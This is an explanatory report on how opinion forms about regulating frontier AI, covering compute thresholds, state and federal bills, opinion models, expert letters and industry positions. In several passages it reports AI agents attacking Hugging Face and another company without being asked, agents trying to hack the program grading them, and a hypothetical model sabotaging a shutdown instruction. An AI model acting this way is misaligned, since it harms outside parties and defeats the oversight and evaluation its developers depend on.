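# How expert and public opinion forms on regulating frontier AI models, and how debate formats shape it

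## What is being argued about, and how do people form opinions on it?

Frontier AI regulation is the existing and proposed rules for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first American statute of this kind in September 2025. By the end of 2026, New York and Illinois had followed, the European Union had its own rules, and members of Congress had written bills that ranged from requiring public reporting to banning some systems outright, with prison terms for violations. Very few members of the public will ever read any of these rules, but pollsters ask for their opinions on them, and researchers, companies and politicians argue over them.

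Since the 1950s, political scientists have studied how people form opinions on a matter like that. Much of their vocabulary still comes from two works, a 1964 essay by Philip Converse and a 1992 book by John Zaller.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company needs to know whether a law applies to it, ideally before it spends money on training, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Legislators have therefore mostly counted the arithmetic operations used in training. Each addition or multiplication is one operation, and the largest models need an enormous number of them.

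California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 training operations. To be covered, a model must also learn from broad data and adapt to many kinds of task, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in stages. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers, and the Illinois law uses the same 10^26, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

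The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and a threshold ten times lower than California's. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption but would not count as a frontier model in California.

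Computing power is a stand-in for a model's capabilities. The Act's explanatory text, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold is expected to change. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing, so a fixed threshold can miss models as capable as those it once covered. The first version of New York's law also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the legislature later removed that clause, which leaves a small, capable imitation outside the law if its own training stays under 10^26 operations. One bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead set the threshold in dollars, covering systems whose computing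 would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. As computing gets cheaper, the amount needed to reach that threshold would rise without a new vote.

These state laws also define the harm they aim to prevent, and the definition is more modest than the public argument might suggest. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future, is a far larger claim, and a person can think it absurd and still fully support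 the state laws.

### From promises to prohibition

The weakest proposal is to rely on voluntary commitments. A company publishes its own safety policy and can rewrite it when it likes. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published such policies, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has also begun signing voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models for national security risks.

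Disclosure duties make the promise legally binding. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours instead of 15 days and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither law sets a safety level that a model must reach. The company writes its own policy, and the state can punish it for hiding or ignoring that policy. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes this as a flexible framework for companies to fill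 in as they learn what works.

Independent audits are one way to check that a company follows its own policy. Illinois is the first state to require them every year, under a law the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California's bill would also have required audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis in California Assembly's *SB 53*. The obvious weakness of such audits is that the developer hires its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would introduce licensed outside verifiers, addresses this by providing for a yearly report to Congress on whether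 the verifiers are independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

People often confuse mandatory testing with licensing, as both come before release. Testing produces information about a model, whereas licensing gives an official the power to refuse its release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and could not release a model without taking part. The White House considered something closer to a licence in May 2026, when the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared it to the Food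 and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

The most restrictive proposals would pause or ban development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before any advanced system went into use, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Because the bill combines a ban, a pause and a licensing scheme, someone who tells a pollster that they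 support it may have only one of them in mind.

Emergency powers don't fit neatly at one point on this scale, since they take effect once something has gone wrong and can accompany light or heavy rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model that, for instance, had sabotaged an instruction to switch off. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI company Anthropic has drafted a bill with a narrower power. Only the Department of Commerce could act against a model, and the department would first have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

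### Who should decide

People disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should write them. Voluntary commitments leave both decisions to the companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins identify the federal government and California, home to many of the largest firms, as the American governments with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers. International bodies could also write rules, and a ban may require them, since a prohibition in one country doesn't stop a laboratory in another. Sanders and Casar would direct the United States to seek agreements that stop superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

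In the United States, the debate is mostly about preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can set a ceiling, which blocks stricter state laws, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones. A draft federal bill of June 2026 came close to a ceiling. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but not those on how people use them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors, was reworking the FRONTIER Act as a floor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

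Whether a voter wants one national standard gives almost no clue to how strict she wants that standard to be. For example, a voter who wants licensing will favour preemption if she expects Congress to be tough and oppose it if she expects Congress to be weak.

### Direction, strength and salience

An opinion has a direction, for or against. Its strength is how firmly a person holds it and how much it would take to change it. Its salience is how much the issue matters to that person compared with prices, health care or immigration. Most polls report direction because it is easy to ask about.

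Politicians have good reason to care more about salience. Gun control is the classic American example. In the late 1970s, survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked why gun permits had large majority support in polls but little success in Congress. Part of their answer was that opponents were more likely than supporters to have written to an official or given money over the issue. A legislator who ignores a large majority in favor of AI audits could face just as little political harm.

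### Cues and frames

Few people have time to study training thresholds, so most rely on elite cues. An elite cue is a signal from a party, an expert or another trusted figure that a person uses in place of studying the issue. This can work well. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing ballot measures on car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and reported in 1994 that those who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like those who knew the details well.

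Relying on cues can also mislead people. In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a welfare proposal, varying its generosity and the party that supposedly backed it. Liberal students supported a harsh plan when they believed Democrats favoured it, conservative students supported a lavish one when they believed Republicans did, and both groups attributed their views to the plan's content. Unlike Lupia's voters, who used a cue to find the policy they wanted, these students relied on the cue in place of the policy's content. Cues about AI can also be ambiguous, because people can read a company's request for regulation either as a warning from those who know the technology best or as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

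Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations come to mind before others. In a 1997 study, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports on the same Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free speech version were more willing to let the Klan hold its rally because they gave more weight to a value they already held, not because they had learned different facts. The same AI bill can likewise be introduced with the question "Should the government make sure that powerful AI is safe?" or "Should the government slow American AI companies while China catches up?"

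### Converse and the missing opinions

All of this assumes that people have an opinion to change, which Philip Converse doubted. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used interviews in which University of Michigan researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

Converse first looked at how often people stayed on the same side of a question. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 did so from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. If people were gradually changing their minds, their answers four years apart should have matched less well than their answers two years apart, but they matched about equally well. Converse proposed that the respondents were a mixture of a minority with firm views, who hardly changed their answers, and a majority who answered as if at random. This explanation fitted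 the data almost perfectly on one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and less exactly on others. He later called the random answers "non-attitudes".

If a share *s* of people always give the same answer and the rest choose between two answers at random, the share who give the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. When that share is 13/20, *s* is 0.3, so the claim implies that only three people in ten have a real opinion on a typical question.

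The main objection is that Converse blamed the people for a fault in the questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that a vague question measures a steady opinion badly, much as an unreliable bathroom scale gives different readings for the same weight. When he estimated and removed this error, the underlying opinions looked far more stable. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on one broad subject and found that the averages could be nearly as stable as party loyalty.

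That is a serious correction, but it applies more to general leanings than to particular opinions. A person may steadily distrust large technology companies, which ten questions would reveal, and still have no view on whether outside auditors should inspect them every year. For a subject as new as frontier AI, Converse's warning seems likely to hold best for the most specific questions.

### Zaller and the crowded mind

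In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller explained the same puzzle by arguing that most people have too many opinions on an issue, and that these conflict. He analyzed opinion in terms of "considerations", which are any reasons that could push a person toward one side. His receive-accept-sample model is named for the three steps that produce a person's answer to a pollster.

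People first have to receive a message, and those who pay more attention to politics receive more messages. They then accept or resist it. They resist messages that clash with their values or their party, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, so less attentive people accept arguments from all sides. People keep the arguments they accept without checking whether they are consistent with each other. When an interviewer asks a question, they average only the considerations that come to mind first, usually the most recent ones, and give that as their answer.

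Suppose a woman holds six considerations in favour of strict AI rules and four against. For simplicity, assume she forms her opinion by drawing three at random and going with the majority. There are 120 ways to draw three from ten. If she then hears and accepts two new arguments against strict rules, she has six considerations on each side and 220 possible draws.

| Considerations for strict rules among the three | Draws with 6 for, 4 against | Draws with 6 for, 6 against |
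|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 1 | 36 | 90 |
| 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Answer is "strict" | 80 of 120 | 110 of 220 |

Her chance of answering "strict" falls from two thirds to one half, although she still holds all her old reasons. In a poll of a thousand people like her, support would drop by about 17 points, and a newspaper would probably report that the public had changed its mind.

The same numbers produce the instability that Converse saw. If she is interviewed twice before the new arguments arrive, with a fresh draw each time, she lands on the same side with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or five times in nine. That is only slightly better than chance, even though she has ten considerations in her head. Framing also affects her answer. If the wording of the question guarantees that one of the three considerations she draws is against strict rules, both of the others must be in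 favour for her to say "strict", and the chance of that drops to 15 in 36, or 42 per cent. If the wording guarantees one in favour, the chance that she says "strict" rises to 83 per cent.

Zaller's model also predicts that when leaders of both parties send the same message, the most attentive citizens move furthest toward it. If the parties disagree, attentive citizens divide along party lines because they can tell which party each message comes from. Several of the AI bills have both a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, so party loyalty gives voters little reason to oppose them.

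The most serious criticism of Zaller's account concerns memory. In a 1995 study, Milton Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau showed people campaign material about two candidates and questioned them again over the following weeks. Participants forgot most of what they had read, yet their ratings of the candidates still reflected it. They seem to have updated their opinion of each candidate as they read and then forgotten the reasons, so the reasons they could still recall were a poor guide to what had formed their view. Forming opinions this way makes more sense for a person whom voters expect to judge than for a policy they have barely heard of. Zaller's account is therefore probably the safer one for something like audit rules, but it may be the wrong one for opinions of Sam Altman or Elon Musk.

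Other critics object that citizens in Zaller's model only receive messages and don't discuss them with each other. In 2003, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people articles that framed campaign finance in different ways and found the usual effect of framing on opinion. The effect disappeared among participants who then discussed the issue in groups whose members had read opposing frames.

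## Which experts, companies and politicians take which side?

People looking for an elite cue on frontier AI will find that trusted figures disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's models. Hinton and Bengio now want governments to restrain the companies that build on that work, while LeCun thinks their worst fears are fanciful. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the American left, and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, both want to prohibit superintelligence. Many people in the debate support some proposals and oppose others, so dividing them into camps for and against regulation hides most of these differences.

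### Positions by proposal

A ban on superintelligence has an unusual mix of supporters. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, have signed a call for one, and so has Bannon. The scientists worry that nobody knows how to control a machine more capable than its builders. Bannon, a nationalist, objects at least as much to the billionaires who would own it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both a ban and a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks careful companies can build it safely.

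Short of a ban, the same scientists want limits that governments can enforce. Russell would require developers to show, before releasing a model, that its risk is acceptably low, much as the builder of a nuclear plant must. Hinton has suggested that governments force companies to devote far more of their computing power to safety research, perhaps a third.

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that language models can't plan or understand the physical world. He thinks it makes little sense to worry about controlling superhuman machines before anyone can design a machine smarter than a house cat. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He would therefore regulate what people build with models rather than the models themselves.

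Ng's comparison is weak because an AI model can do damage before anyone has built a product with it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. A rule about finished products would not have covered that test. The incident is much weaker evidence about human extinction, and LeCun may still be right about that.

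Other critics put present harms first. In 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote that talk of powerful future AI distracts from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They want binding rules, which puts them closer to Sanders than to Ng, but a law aimed at catastrophes does little about the harms they describe.

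Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, wants a federal law to override state rules on how developers build models. It also defends open models, which anyone may download and modify. Trump opposes any slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in September 2026, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Not everyone in his party agrees. Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory federal testing, and Bannon wants a ban.

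| Proposal | Supporters include | Opponents include |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Bannon, Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Amodei, Trump |
| Safety duties and liability in California's SB 1047 (2024) | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun, Ng |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Senator Ted Cruz, Andreessen Horowitz | Bannon, Hawley, Amodei |
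| Coordinated slowdown (2026) | Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Trump |

Bannon and Amodei were allies on state laws but disagree about a ban. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but two years later its chief executive endorsed a slowdown.

### SB 1047, the bill that made people choose

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its main threshold combined 10^26 training operations, a figure California later reused, with a minimum training cost. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) gives that cost as more than $100 million.

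Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" (the bill's phrase, quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation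 and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the computing cost $100 million. SB 53, which California passed a year later, caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than a hundred employees of leading AI companies backed it, as did Musk, although his own company xAI would have had to obey it. Anthropic first asked for changes so that the state would punish developers for actual harm and interfere less beforehand. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

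OpenAI replied that Congress should handle the risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its head office to Texas. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had a better objection. Developers can't switch off copies of an open model on other people's machines, so fear of liability might stop them from publishing their models. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but Li and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, so Californians who usually follow the Democratic Party's lead had no clear party position to follow.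 Both sides could also cite polls, but the polls used different questions.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, even though legislators had already softened its enforcement. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that an earlier version would have created a new department, the Frontier Model Division, and that legislators replaced it with a board inside an existing agency.

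Governor Newsom noted in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which he presented as an achievement to protect. The bill's sponsors cited the same figure that day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) to argue that the veto set back responsible AI far beyond California.

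Newsom's main stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting.

Size probably didn't decide the matter, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and companies. The two bills differ mainly in what they demand. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or audits, and it doesn't forbid a company to release a dangerous model. A politician's stated objection to a bill can therefore be a poor guide to which bill he would sign. In Newsom's defence, he had asked a group of experts led by Li and two colleagues for advice after the veto, and their report recommended the kind of transparency that SB 53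 requires.

### The moratorium and the federal turn

After the veto, opponents of state rules turned to Congress. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. He and his allies in the industry argued that start-ups couldn't follow fifty sets of rules and that China would gain from the confusion.

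Opposition to the moratorium came largely from the right. Seventeen Republican governors wrote against it, and Bannon campaigned against it as a gift to technology companies. Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that a ten-year freeze was too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

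That number makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise collapsed, and many senators who wanted a national standard disliked this proposal or didn't want to delay the budget over it. The vote is good evidence that a moratorium with nothing to replace the state laws had too little support to survive, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate frontier models. In December 2025, Trump tried another approach, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

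The administration was less consistent about federal rules. In May 2026 it was still considering something close to a licence, but under the federal order issued in June, review was voluntary for developers.

### Four letters and what a signature is worth

Scientists and engineers in these disputes have repeatedly signed letters to show how many of them share a position. The best-known letters, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, contain very different requests.

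| Letter | What it asks for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | All laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if they refuse | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Priority for the risk of extinction, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, with no policy attached | Several hundred scientists and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
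| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Bannon |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies |

The statements signed by people at the AI labs make the mildest demands. Altman and Amodei could sign a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023 because it did not commit them to any action. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by lab employees, warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun human control. Yet it asked only for the means to slow down, which an engineer could support while hoping they would never be used.

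The signers' reasons vary too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he wanted to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If every engineer privately favours slowing down but thinks the others don't, nobody will propose it, and a public list of names can show them that others agree. Laura Weidinger, another signer, wrote in general terms about governance and the public interest. In 2023, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed early signers of the pause letter and found that many had never expected a pause but had wanted to draw attention to the speed of the AI race.

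A signature therefore shows that a named person was willing to endorse a particular text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2026 letter, which is enough to refute the claim that no serious expert worries about losing control of AI. But signatures can't show what share of experts agree, because signers select themselves and the letter doesn't list people who read it and declined. A missing name is just as hard to interpret. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter because he expected China to carry on if America stopped, although he thought the danger was real. Early copies of that letter even included LeCun's name, which someone had added without his knowledge.

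A survey of a defined group is better for estimating what share of the group holds a view. For a study published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of those invited responded, so self-selection is still a problem, but its possible size is known.

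### September 2026 and the call to slow down

Two months after the employees' letter, Amodei, a chief executive, asked for more than they had in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a swarm of badly aligned agents would try to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

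The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they could inspect training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

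Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. A signer of the 2023 letter could answer that the tools for an agreed slowdown take years to build, so it would have been useful to start building them then.

The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development "in nine startling hours" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but their versions of it differed. Altman promised access for evaluators, and a day later wrote that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and recommended his own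 plan for an industry standards body that would test models with federal agencies.

Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he said research would probably not slow and companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address Amodei's main worry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released, and a company can automate its own research without selling anything.

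Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown. He says in the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace, and that Meta delayed its Muse model for months without asking rivals to do the same. He supports independent evaluators as good practice, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026). He expects customers to avoid agents that disobey them and courts to punish companies whose agents do harm.

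Those incentives are real but limited. Hugging Face was not the customer in OpenAI's test, so market pressure would have done little to protect it. A court can make a company pay for damage to outsiders only up to what the company owns, so liability is weakest against the disasters that Amodei describes. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also attacked a real company, during an evaluation in early August. The article quotes Zuckerberg's argument from the same month that delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead.

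A global agreement would need both the US and China, but neither government was interested. Trump dismissed the idea, and China's state-run *Global Times* described it as a way to shut China out of AI governance, according to Alberto.

### The accord and what came after

On September 29, Trump gathered industry executives at the White House and presented the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his new official name for AI). Six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

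The accord is one page long, has no legal force and sets no limit on the pace of development. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

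Companies that had quarrelled for two weeks could all sign the accord because it left the hard questions open. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the company and watch models during training, but under the accord a firm could hire a consultant to review its paperwork once a year and claim compliance. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

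In November, Amodei went further than he had in September by outlining a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from completely taking over their own improvement, and pace frontier development as a whole. He treats these measures as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, according to the commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This was a major change from Anthropic's lukewarm letter about SB 1047.

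Nvidia makes most of the chips that train frontier models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his tone on AI. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he told a meeting hosted by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products. He also said that the United States should move "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. By October he was calling AI "potentially dangerous", urging cooperation with China on safety and promising $250 million for safety research in Britain, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Says US ‘Absolutely Must’ Work With China*.

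Huang resigned on November 12, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. He left after reports of affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*. Huang denied that he had compromised national security. The industry has lost its best-known opponent of a slowdown, whom Trump listened to, but his departure doesn't indicate that Nvidia has changed its view of regulation. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview on December 1, Huang still defended open models, provided they are evaluated and have security safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*.

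### Who stands to gain

Each side accuses the other of arguing out of financial self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the accusation against supporters of regulation its classic form in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal Sunday sales. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, compared sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies to the bootleggers. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei called for a slowdown, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

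The usual argument is that compliance has a fixed cost, which weighs more heavily on small companies. If obeying a law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on compliance, one with $500 million would spend 2 per cent, and one with $50 million would spend 20 per cent and might give up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this argument against Amodei and says that heavy rules would strangle new companies "in the cradle".

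The claim that large AI companies want safety laws to hold back smaller rivals is a weak objection to the existing state laws. The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, so companies below that threshold are exempt from them. The claim also fits poorly with California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for a licensing system a year earlier, which suggests that a company may like regulation in general but resist a particular bill that would bind it.

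The charge is stronger against a coordinated slowdown. An agreed limit on progress would tend to preserve the companies' ranking at the time it began, and Amodei proposed his while Anthropic was ahead. He also wants the government to allow some coordination among competitors, which competition law exists to prevent. He acknowledges that he has long faced the accusation, and he called Huang's earlier claim that he wanted to control the whole industry an "outrageous lie". The plan's design is a better defence, since outside evaluators would monitor Anthropic too and governments would have to approve the coordination.

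But those evaluators have to be independent. The American Conservative says METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, whatever Amodei's intentions.

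Opponents of regulation can be accused of self-interest at least as easily as its supporters. Slower training would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and The Business Index's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says $5.3 Trillion Rides On AI Staying Unregulated* (2026) argues that Huang's stance protected his company's value. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026) notes that he pressed Washington for policies that suited Nvidia, such as chip exports to China and access to open models. Andreessen Horowitz profits if its start-ups avoid the costs of regulation, and the firm has funded super PACs to promote its view. Huang accused laboratories of stressing security dangers because they planned to sell security products.

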